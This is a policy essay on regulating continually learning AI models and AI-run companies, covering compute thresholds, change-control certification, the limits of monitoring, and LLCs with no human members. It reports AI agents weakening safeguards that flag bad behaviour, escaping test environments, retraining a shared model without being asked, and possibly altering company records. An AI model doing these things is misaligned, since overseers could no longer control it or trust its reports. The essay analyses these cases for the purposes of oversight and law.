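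Adding the updates together makes more sense, since each one builds on the weights the previous one left. But Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the harder question of whether all the compute used to run a continually learning model should count as training compute. They worry that a threshold would then cover too many models to single out the most capable. Their concern is reasonable, since a continually learning model that used all of OpenAI's inference chips, at about 10²⁵ FLOP a day, would cross the American states' threshold in ten days, even if it had learned only minor facts about its users, such as their favourite restaurants.

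Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask whether the law should consider how densely a system updates its weights, so that ordinary use would count for less than intensive training. The law could count only the compute that goes into updates, but the boundary is unclear. A model's attempts at practice problems in a developer's laboratory are plainly part of training. Composer makes its attempts while serving customers, so the same computation both provides the service and produces training data. A reasonable compromise would count a conversation only if the system learned from it.

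The table compares these rules for a version of M that uses 10²² FLOP a day, including 10²⁰ for the updates and 9 × 10²⁰ for the conversations it learns from.

| What officials count | FLOP a day | Time to reach 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Each update separately | 10²⁰ per update | Never |
| All updates together | 10²⁰ | 1,000 days |
| Updates and the conversations behind them | 10²¹ | 100 days |
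| Everything M does | 10²² | 10 days |

All four rules could miss a change that improves a model using little compute. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave an open model with 27 billion parameters access to its own weights and its marked answers to practice maths problems. The model wrote code that altered the weights, tried out the altered version, and kept an edit only if it helped. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The sessions that produced its largest gains each took a few hours on one chip. An H100 running at full speed for five hours performs about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a five-hundredth of the level at which MIRI's monitoring begins.

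The edits are weak evidence that a model can give itself new abilities, because they targeted a fault: the model often repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. In five of the first eight sessions that included a final check, it withdrew its edit. Still, a running total of compute would work better as a signal that M needs another test than as proof that M has changed very little.

### Copies that learn separately or together

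Suppose 10,000 owners each have a copy of M that learns from its own work, using 10¹⁹ FLOP a day. Together the copies use 10²³ FLOP on the first day, but one copy would take 27 years to use that much. If the copies never share what they learn, the total is a poor measure of how much learning any one copy has done. If the operator combines their lessons every night into one set of weights, the total is the right figure, because all of that learning has gone into one model. Officials should therefore add up the updates that contributed to each set of weights, including those that came from other copies.

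Copies of a model that learn separately are hard to test. Paula (2026) studied small models that adapt to one person's tasks on a laptop and may forget earlier abilities as they adapt. If one copy in 1,000 had become dangerous, an inspector who tested 100 copies at random would have about a 10% chance of finding a dangerous one. The inspector would also need access to private laptops.

When copies pool their learning, testers have only one model to examine, but a bad update reaches every copy. In an experiment from Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, an agent asked to fix one application retrained a shared model without being told to, which changed every service that used the model. Copies can also pool their learning through a shared file of notes, which adds nothing to the count of training compute.

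### Changes that regulators approve in advance

Makers of medical devices in the United States can already get future changes approved in advance by submitting a "predetermined change control plan" when they first apply to sell a device. The Food and Drug Administration's guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application for each. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024), which covers an earlier version of the guidance, notes that such plans may particularly suit AI devices designed to evolve.

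The maker of a program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. It would release each new version only if that version found at least as many strokes in a fixed set of test scans. The program's purpose stays the same, and doctors can say what counts as an improvement.

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, which must pass a conformity assessment before sale. A substantial modification normally requires a new assessment, but changes from learning are exempt if the provider specified them in the original one, as Usama and Qadir note. The exemption helps the maker of a hiring program more than the developer of M, because general-purpose models don't go through that assessment.

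Approval in advance is useful only if someone can show that an update changed what it was supposed to change and little else. Usama and Qadir knew of no method that did this for language models, so they designed one. Before training, the developer states which questions the update should affect and publishes a hash of that statement, so nobody can rewrite it later without being noticed. After training, the developer gives the old and new models a sample of other questions and counts how many answers differ, which doesn't require knowing the right answers.

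If an update had changed 2% of those other answers, the chance of seeing no change in n questions would be 0.98ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 149 questions. A developer who keeps checking the results and stops as soon as they look good is more likely to pass by luck. A stricter version of the test that accounts for this requires 451 questions with no changes.

When Usama and Qadir trained updates in the ordinary way with LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little computing power, none passed even a 5% limit. Most passed after the researchers added a penalty for departing from the old model's answers on a sample of everyday questions. With a strong penalty, the medical update changed 1.4% of Qwen's non-medical answers instead of 9.9%, though Qwen lost part of its small gain in medicine. The penalty also cut the drift after four updates from 19% to 4.3% for Qwen and from 41%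 to 5.8% for Llama.

A ban could borrow much of this procedure. A developer would publish its plan and release tests before training, and any version outside the plan would need a new certificate. The procedure fails when the change is a general ability that nobody planned. A stroke detector has a narrow purpose, but a developer that wants M to get better at most kinds of work would have to list nearly every ability in its plan, so almost no change could violate it. A dangerous ability could also develop under a narrower plan, since a model that gets better at finding software faults may also get better at hacking.

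An average can also hide the changes that matter most. If one question in 1,000 concerns biological weapons, M could change its answer to every one of them and still pass a 2% limit. The method also works only for answers that are easy to compare. In open-ended chat, processing requests in different batches changed the substance of 11% to 21% of an unchanged model's replies, and no update passed. An agent's work over several days resembles chat more than a multiple-choice exam.

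### Keeping a certificate up to date

The strictest approach is to freeze each release. The developer may serve only weights that testers have examined, and what M can store in its notes is limited. Any learning happens in a separate copy, which testers must examine before the developer serves it. Users would have to tolerate a model that keeps making mistakes they have already corrected. Inspectors would also have to check which weights are actually loaded on the chips.

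*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows why a matching file doesn't prove that a model is unchanged. Compressed models round each weight to one of a few permitted values. Liu and colleagues taught running models new facts through weight changes too small to affect the rounding, so rounding the weights again produced the original file exactly. Several published models learned 83% to 99% of the facts this way. Liu and colleagues don't claim that tests of the original model still apply to the updated one. One advantage for regulators is that an operator can subtract the update and return to exactly the version that testers approved.

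A second approach lets M learn but limits how far it may change. The distance between old and new weights is a poor measure of that change. In one failed run by Liu and colleagues, every weight stayed within its permitted range, yet the model lost nearly all ability to predict text. Changes in the model's answers are more informative. Across 256 trained variants, Usama and Qadir found that the average shift in the probabilities a model gave to each answer had a correlation of 0.94 with the rate of unintended changes.

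Any limit should cover a system's notes as well as its weights. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) describes a method that puts task-specific lessons into the model's input and makes the weights diverge up to 70% less from the original. This reduces forgetting, but a limit on the weights alone would miss what the system learned through its input.

Regulators could also repeat the tests. *SafeAnchor* (2026) gives a model 200 harmful requests after every round of training and compares its refusal rate with the original one, so that small declines can't build up unnoticed. If the rate falls too far, the model gets a short burst of safety training and is tested again. With 200 requests and a refusal rate of 90%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way. The bigger limitation for a ban is that a model may refuse to do something it is able to do, and thorough tests of ability can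 take days. The Oxford article warns that a continually learning model might also learn from the tests. An operator can keep test conversations out of the training data only if it knows which ones they are, which makes surprise inspections harder.

Continuous monitoring is faster. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes safety arguments that evidence from daily use can strengthen or overturn. But monitoring covers only what people ask a system to do. If nobody asks M to attack a power grid, the logs will contain no evidence that it has gained the ability. The Oxford article expresses hope that researchers will learn to check whether the parts of a network responsible for safe behaviour survive each update, but the tools don't exist yet, according to the article. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of AI that predicts how its surroundings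 will respond to actions, found little direct evidence on automatic re-certification of systems that keep changing.

Freezing each released version seems the only safe choice at present for models near a legal limit. Models far below the limit could keep learning and be retested whenever their answers or total training compute changed by a set amount. This would require predicting how much a model can change between tests.

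### Evidence that could put a bound on drift

A developer could let a model learn from real use for a year and save its weights and notes every week. Each week the developer would use quick measurements to predict how much the model's dangerous skills had grown. Independent testers would later test every saved version with good scaffolds and large token budgets. Some runs should include people who try to teach the model harmful skills. If the quick measurements gave warning of every large jump, regulators could rely on them between full tests.

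Usama and Qadir tried something similar on a small scale. Before the final check, they used a separate set of questions to estimate an upper limit on the rate of unintended changes from each update. The actual rate stayed within that limit in all 256 variants, although nothing guarantees this. The result is encouraging, but it covers changes in answers to multiple-choice questions, not new abilities.

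The experiment would also have to be large. If 299 weeks of learning passed without a dangerous jump, regulators could be 95% confident that the risk was below 1% a week. But a risk of 1% a week adds up to 41% over a year. To show that the yearly risk was below about 5%, they would need to show that the weekly risk was below 0.1%, which takes about 3,000 weeks without a jump. Sixty models could supply that evidence in a year if they learned in much the same way as the model awaiting a certificate, but a model more capable than all sixty might learn differently.

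## Whether a company run by AI can be the regulated unit

If M keeps learning while it runs a company, testers have to examine both M and whatever the company has built around it. A law could instead regulate the company itself, by forbidding anyone to let AI run one. Rules that apply to AI developers above a spending threshold would not achieve this, because a company that rents M may never train a model.

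### What follows from copying

*What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), by the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, describes a company in which AI fills every job, including chief executive. Patel assumes that AI can already do almost anything a person can. Companies today struggle to find and train good engineers, but an automated company could copy its best engineer any number of times, or copy a whole team and give each copy a different project. Google could replace its 30,000 middle managers with copies of one AI executive. A central AI would absorb what all the copies learned, and the owners could duplicate the entire firm.

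Patel is only 25% sure that such firms would work roughly like this. The most certain part is that skills can be copied, because M's weights are a file. A team's scaffold and notes are files too, so anyone who can copy M can copy the team. The cost of training M is also shared across every copy, so it is worth teaching M far more law or chemistry than any one employee would need.

Patel's claims about how well the copies would cooperate are conjecture. Patel claims that copying would end the principal-agent problem, in which employees pursue their own aims instead of the owner's. But in the sepsis experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues, teams of identical agents often made worse choices than a single agent. Patel also expects copies to communicate with almost no misunderstanding by exchanging the numbers inside their networks instead of words. Cursor's Composer already pools lessons from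 many users, but only for programming.

Duplicating a whole company is the most speculative step in the argument. The owner can copy files, but not a factory, a banking licence or a contract with a customer, and a hundred identical firms would compete for the same buyers. Patel accepts that firms would still need profits and losses to judge whether their plans worked, and doesn't think one firm would inevitably take over the economy.

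### How much of a company AI can run

Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety company, have tried letting AI run a small shop. In the first phase, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a self-service store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for a month, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*. Staff talked it into selling metal cubes at a large loss.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the shop used newer models and better tools, including a web browser and a stock list that showed what each item had cost. The shop expanded to New York and London, and weeks with losses became rare. One of the most useful changes was an instruction to check prices and delivery times before answering a customer.

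The shopkeeper also got an AI chief executive, which helped much less. It cut discounts by about 80%, but it tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which also cost the shop money. It approved the shopkeeper's requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for a later date until an employee told them it was illegal. American law has banned such contracts since 1958. Anthropic notes that the two agents had the same underlying model and many of the same blind spots. This counts against Patel's idea of copied managers, at least with the models of 2025.

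The shop's improvement is weak evidence that AI could run a whole company. People delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and helped the agents recover from their mistakes. The AI shopkeeper could not pay for anything itself, so a person had to approve every purchase. The shop's failures are also weak evidence of what the much stronger models of late 2026 can do.

Research at the leading laboratories is a harder test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) describes how the company's researchers use agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates. The table shows the share of tasks that agents finished without human help.

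| Research task | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Watching training runs for problems | – | 79% (August to mid-October) |
| Writing code that runs models for users | – | 25% (August to mid-October) |

People chose to delegate these tasks. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the agents may have improved less than the figures suggest. The figures also don't measure whether agents could choose the right tasks.

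A company also has to complete long chains of tasks, where failures compound. If each task had an independent 46% chance of success, a chain of ten would succeed about once in 2,400 attempts (0.46¹⁰). Three tries at each task, with a perfect check on the results, would raise the chain's chance of success to about 18%. People at OpenAI therefore still have many failures to fix.

People also still supply much of the judgement. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), researchers complained about the agents' research judgement and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. But the researchers said Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, helped produce key insights for the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

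Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. That share was 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Both companies' figures cover research, where results are often easy to check, and leave out sales, hiring, legal disputes and the choice of what business to be in.

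### Why a ban need not cover every large company

Large companies already outperform any individual. No one person could develop a vaccine and make a billion doses of it. A critic could say that if collective ability makes superintelligence dangerous, a ban should cover drug companies too. The law professor Shawn Bayern suggests in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (Bayern, 2019) that conventional companies "may simply be a quaint form of artificial intelligence", because procedures direct the people in them much as software would.

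The ban proposals avoid this result by naming AI, so they don't cover a company that uses none. But supporters still have to explain why an ability that is legal in a group of people should be illegal in a group of AI copies.

Speed is one possible reason for a ban, though a weak one by itself. A company's rivals and regulators think about as fast as its managers do, so they usually have time to react. OpenAI's agents on the Navier–Stokes problem wrote about five times as fast as a person thinks, and a company made of such agents could carry out a plan before a court had scheduled a hearing. But automated trading firms already act faster than any human supervisor, and stock exchanges handle this by halting trading automatically when prices move too far.

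Supporters can also point to quality of thought. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves over the internet. Similarly, a qualitatively better mind might have ideas that a company may never produce, however many people it adds, because they are beyond all of them. This is a good reason to treat a quality superintelligence differently from a company, but it doesn't help justify banning a firm made of copies no cleverer than ordinary employees.

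The most convincing difference is that human members can refuse. Suppose a plot to overthrow a government needs 100 employees, and each has a 5% chance of refusing and telling the police. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses is only 0.6% (0.95¹⁰⁰). If the plot instead uses 100 copies of M that all make the same choice, and M has a 5% chance of refusing, the chance that none refuses is 95%.

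Real employees are less independent than this. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that cheated in emissions tests, and it took outside researchers to expose the fraud. Copies of M with different instructions and notes may also differ from one another, and a developer might train M to refuse crimes more reliably than people do. But the public would then have to rely on that training, and one flaw in it would affect every copy. A company that needs many people to cooperate with its plans has a safeguard, which it loses when M takes over their jobs.

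### Three places to draw the line

A law could ban companies in which AI makes more than a certain share of the decisions. Whether a company exceeded that share would depend heavily on what officials counted, as the figures from OpenAI and Anthropic show. At OpenAI, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. If each researcher also works eight hours a day, agents account for 5.7 ÷ 6.7, or 85%, of the total hours.

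| What officials count | AI's share | Above a limit of 50%? |
|---|---|---|
| Research hours at OpenAI | 85% | Yes |
| Research at Anthropic in which AI is at least a collaborator | Over 90% | Yes |
| Research at Anthropic that AI leads | 26% | No |
| Research at Anthropic that AI does entirely alone | 0% | No |

A company could also lower the share without giving people more control, for example by asking them to make thousands of trivial decisions. Weighting each decision by its importance would prevent that, but officials and companies would argue about the weights.

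The evidence would come mostly from the company. Anthropic produced its figures by gathering about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorting them into 542 categories. Claude then investigated how much of the work AI did, and a separate copy of Claude graded the results. This method is reasonable for a public report, but a court would want better evidence before closing a business. An AI that ran the company might also be able to alter the records. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its programming agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI.

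Outside inspectors would help, though they might not settle the matter. METR had unusually deep access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. A government inspector could insist on keeping such evidence for use in court, but METR and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret much of it. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to give several outside organisations lasting access, which would at least let them compare one year with the next.

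A ban could also draw the line at whether a human approves each stage, as the UK bill does in its ban on automated AI research. Nobody could approve every action. Anthropic analysed over a billion decisions by its agents in August 2026, and reviewing a billion at ten seconds each would take about 17,000 people working full time for a month. Anthropic relies on software instead. One program blocked about one action in 47,000 before it happened. Another flags about 100,000 records a week for a closer look, and people see only the 50 or so with the highest priority.

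Having a person approve only a few important stages is more practical, and it stopped the shopkeeper in Project Vend from spending money without permission. But that person may know only what the AI reports. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude found a fault in a data-processing system, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to put it into use. The engineer could refuse, but might have little to base a refusal on besides Claude's report.

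A record of refusals wouldn't prove that a reviewer was careful either, since the shop's AI chief executive turned down roughly one request in nine and still let money leave the business. A better check would be to plant faulty proposals and count how many the reviewer catches. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by projecting false images of weapons onto their screens. If a director approved 18 of 20 plans with obvious faults, a regulator would have good reason to treat the director's approval as nominal.

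The last possible test is whether the firm could run without people. In *Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history of the next few years, the first companies without human workers appear in 2032 and are mostly gimmicks, with human boards acting much like managers. Later firms keep a human board and some human employees but have effectively no people in management. A ban on companies with no human workers would cover the early companies but miss the later ones that AI manages. It would also miss Project Vend, because people stacked the shelves.

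A test of management would be more useful. A regulator could order a company to switch M off for a week and see whether its people could keep essential services going, or at least close them down safely. The opposite drill, in which the people leave and M carries on, would give better evidence of what M can do, but it would be reckless with a company that might be dangerous.

Bayern argues that no rule could separate an autonomous company from a nearly autonomous one. A firm might have a single human owner who could overrule its software but never does. The drill and the planted proposals partly answer this, because they test whether the owner can take over and notices bad decisions. But they can't show whether the firm is a threat. A laboratory with attentive human managers might pass every test and still build a superintelligence. An automated chain of snack shops might endanger nobody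 even if it failed them all. The tests would therefore work better as licence conditions for companies that run power grids, banks or AI laboratories than as a definition of what a ban forbids.

### Companies with no human members

A law that made a company responsible would normally rely on the people who own or direct it. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) argues that American law already allows a company to have none. The method uses a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible kind of business whose owners are called members:

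1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement, the company's internal rules, under which the company does whatever a certain program decides.
3. The founder transfers the program and its computers to the company.
4. The founder leaves.

The company can then own property, sign contracts and go to court, and nobody can overrule the program. A model law that more than twenty states use would dissolve the company after 90 days without members, but Bayern says the operating agreement can change that. New York's law allows 180 days or any other period the agreement sets.

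The lawyer Matthew Scherer disputes this in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (Scherer, 2018). As Bayern recounts the argument, New York defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", so a company that loses its last member is no longer an LLC. Scherer also thinks courts would reject a result so far from what legislators intended. Bayern replies that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the same law says when an LLC without members can continue. Bayern's reading of the wording seems stronger. But legislators probably had a temporary gap in mind, such as the months after a sole owner dies, and a judge might well refuse to let a company continue without members indefinitely.

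Winning that argument might not help the critics much, because a founder can get nearly the same result without an empty company. Two LLCs can each become the only member of the other. Or a founder can pay 1,000 strangers to become members, require 990 of them to agree to any change, and pay 20 of them to vote against everything. At most 980 could then vote in favour, so the program would stay in charge. States normally leave a company's internal rules to the state that registered it, so a founder would need only one permissive state. *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021) reports that several states have already changed their laws to accommodate businesses that operate entirely through computer code.

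*Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018), by another law professor, argues that human survival may depend on rejecting Bayern's premises. Bayern's claim is narrower than that reaction suggests. A company without members still has to obey outside regulation, a state can ask a court to dissolve it, and legislators can change the statutes. Legislators could require every company to name a living person who has the power to stop it and is liable for failing to stop it. A dishonest founder could give a false name, since operating agreements are private, but banks and cloud companies could check that the person exists before opening an account.

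### Fines, dissolution and prison

Michalski explains in *How to Sue a Robot* (2018) that victims can't sue M itself because robots are property. But if M injures someone while acting for an LLC, the victim can sue the LLC. If M ignores the case, the court can rule against the company, though collecting the money is harder.

A fine deters an ordinary company because its owners lose money and its managers may lose their jobs. M has no salary to lose, but an instruction to make a profit might lead it to avoid fines. Suppose a crime earns the company $50 million and the fine is $200 million. If the court can reach only $10 million of the company's money, the company still gains $40 million. A law could require a deposit of $200 million before the company starts trading, but that would also keep out most small businesses.

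Dissolution does more damage to a human company than to one that M runs. When a court closes an ordinary firm, its staff find other jobs and much of its shared knowledge disappears. Anyone with a backup of M, its scaffold and its notes could register a new LLC and have the same workforce running the same day. The new firm would lack the old one's licences, contracts and bank accounts, which matters to a business with customers but much less to a secret project. Forfeiture of the weights, as the UK bill provides, would be a more serious penalty, but it works only if the court can find every copy.

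The long prison sentences in the British and American bills can't affect M, but they could deter the people who set up the company. The offence should be creating or funding a company that nobody can stop, because prosecutors would usually fail if they had to prove that the founder foresaw a crime M committed three years later. Threatening shareholders would do less to control the company's daily decisions. Patel expects outside shareholders to know almost nothing about the firm, while its AI executives know everything about it.

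Courts can also order a company to change what it does. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped from testing environments, and asked for an order requiring safeguards. If OpenAI ignored such an order, a judge could punish its executives for contempt of court. If a company had no members or managers, the judge would have to address the order to the cloud provider that runs M and the bank that holds the company's money. Those businesses could stop the company within hours, unless it owned its chips and kept them in a country that ignored the court.
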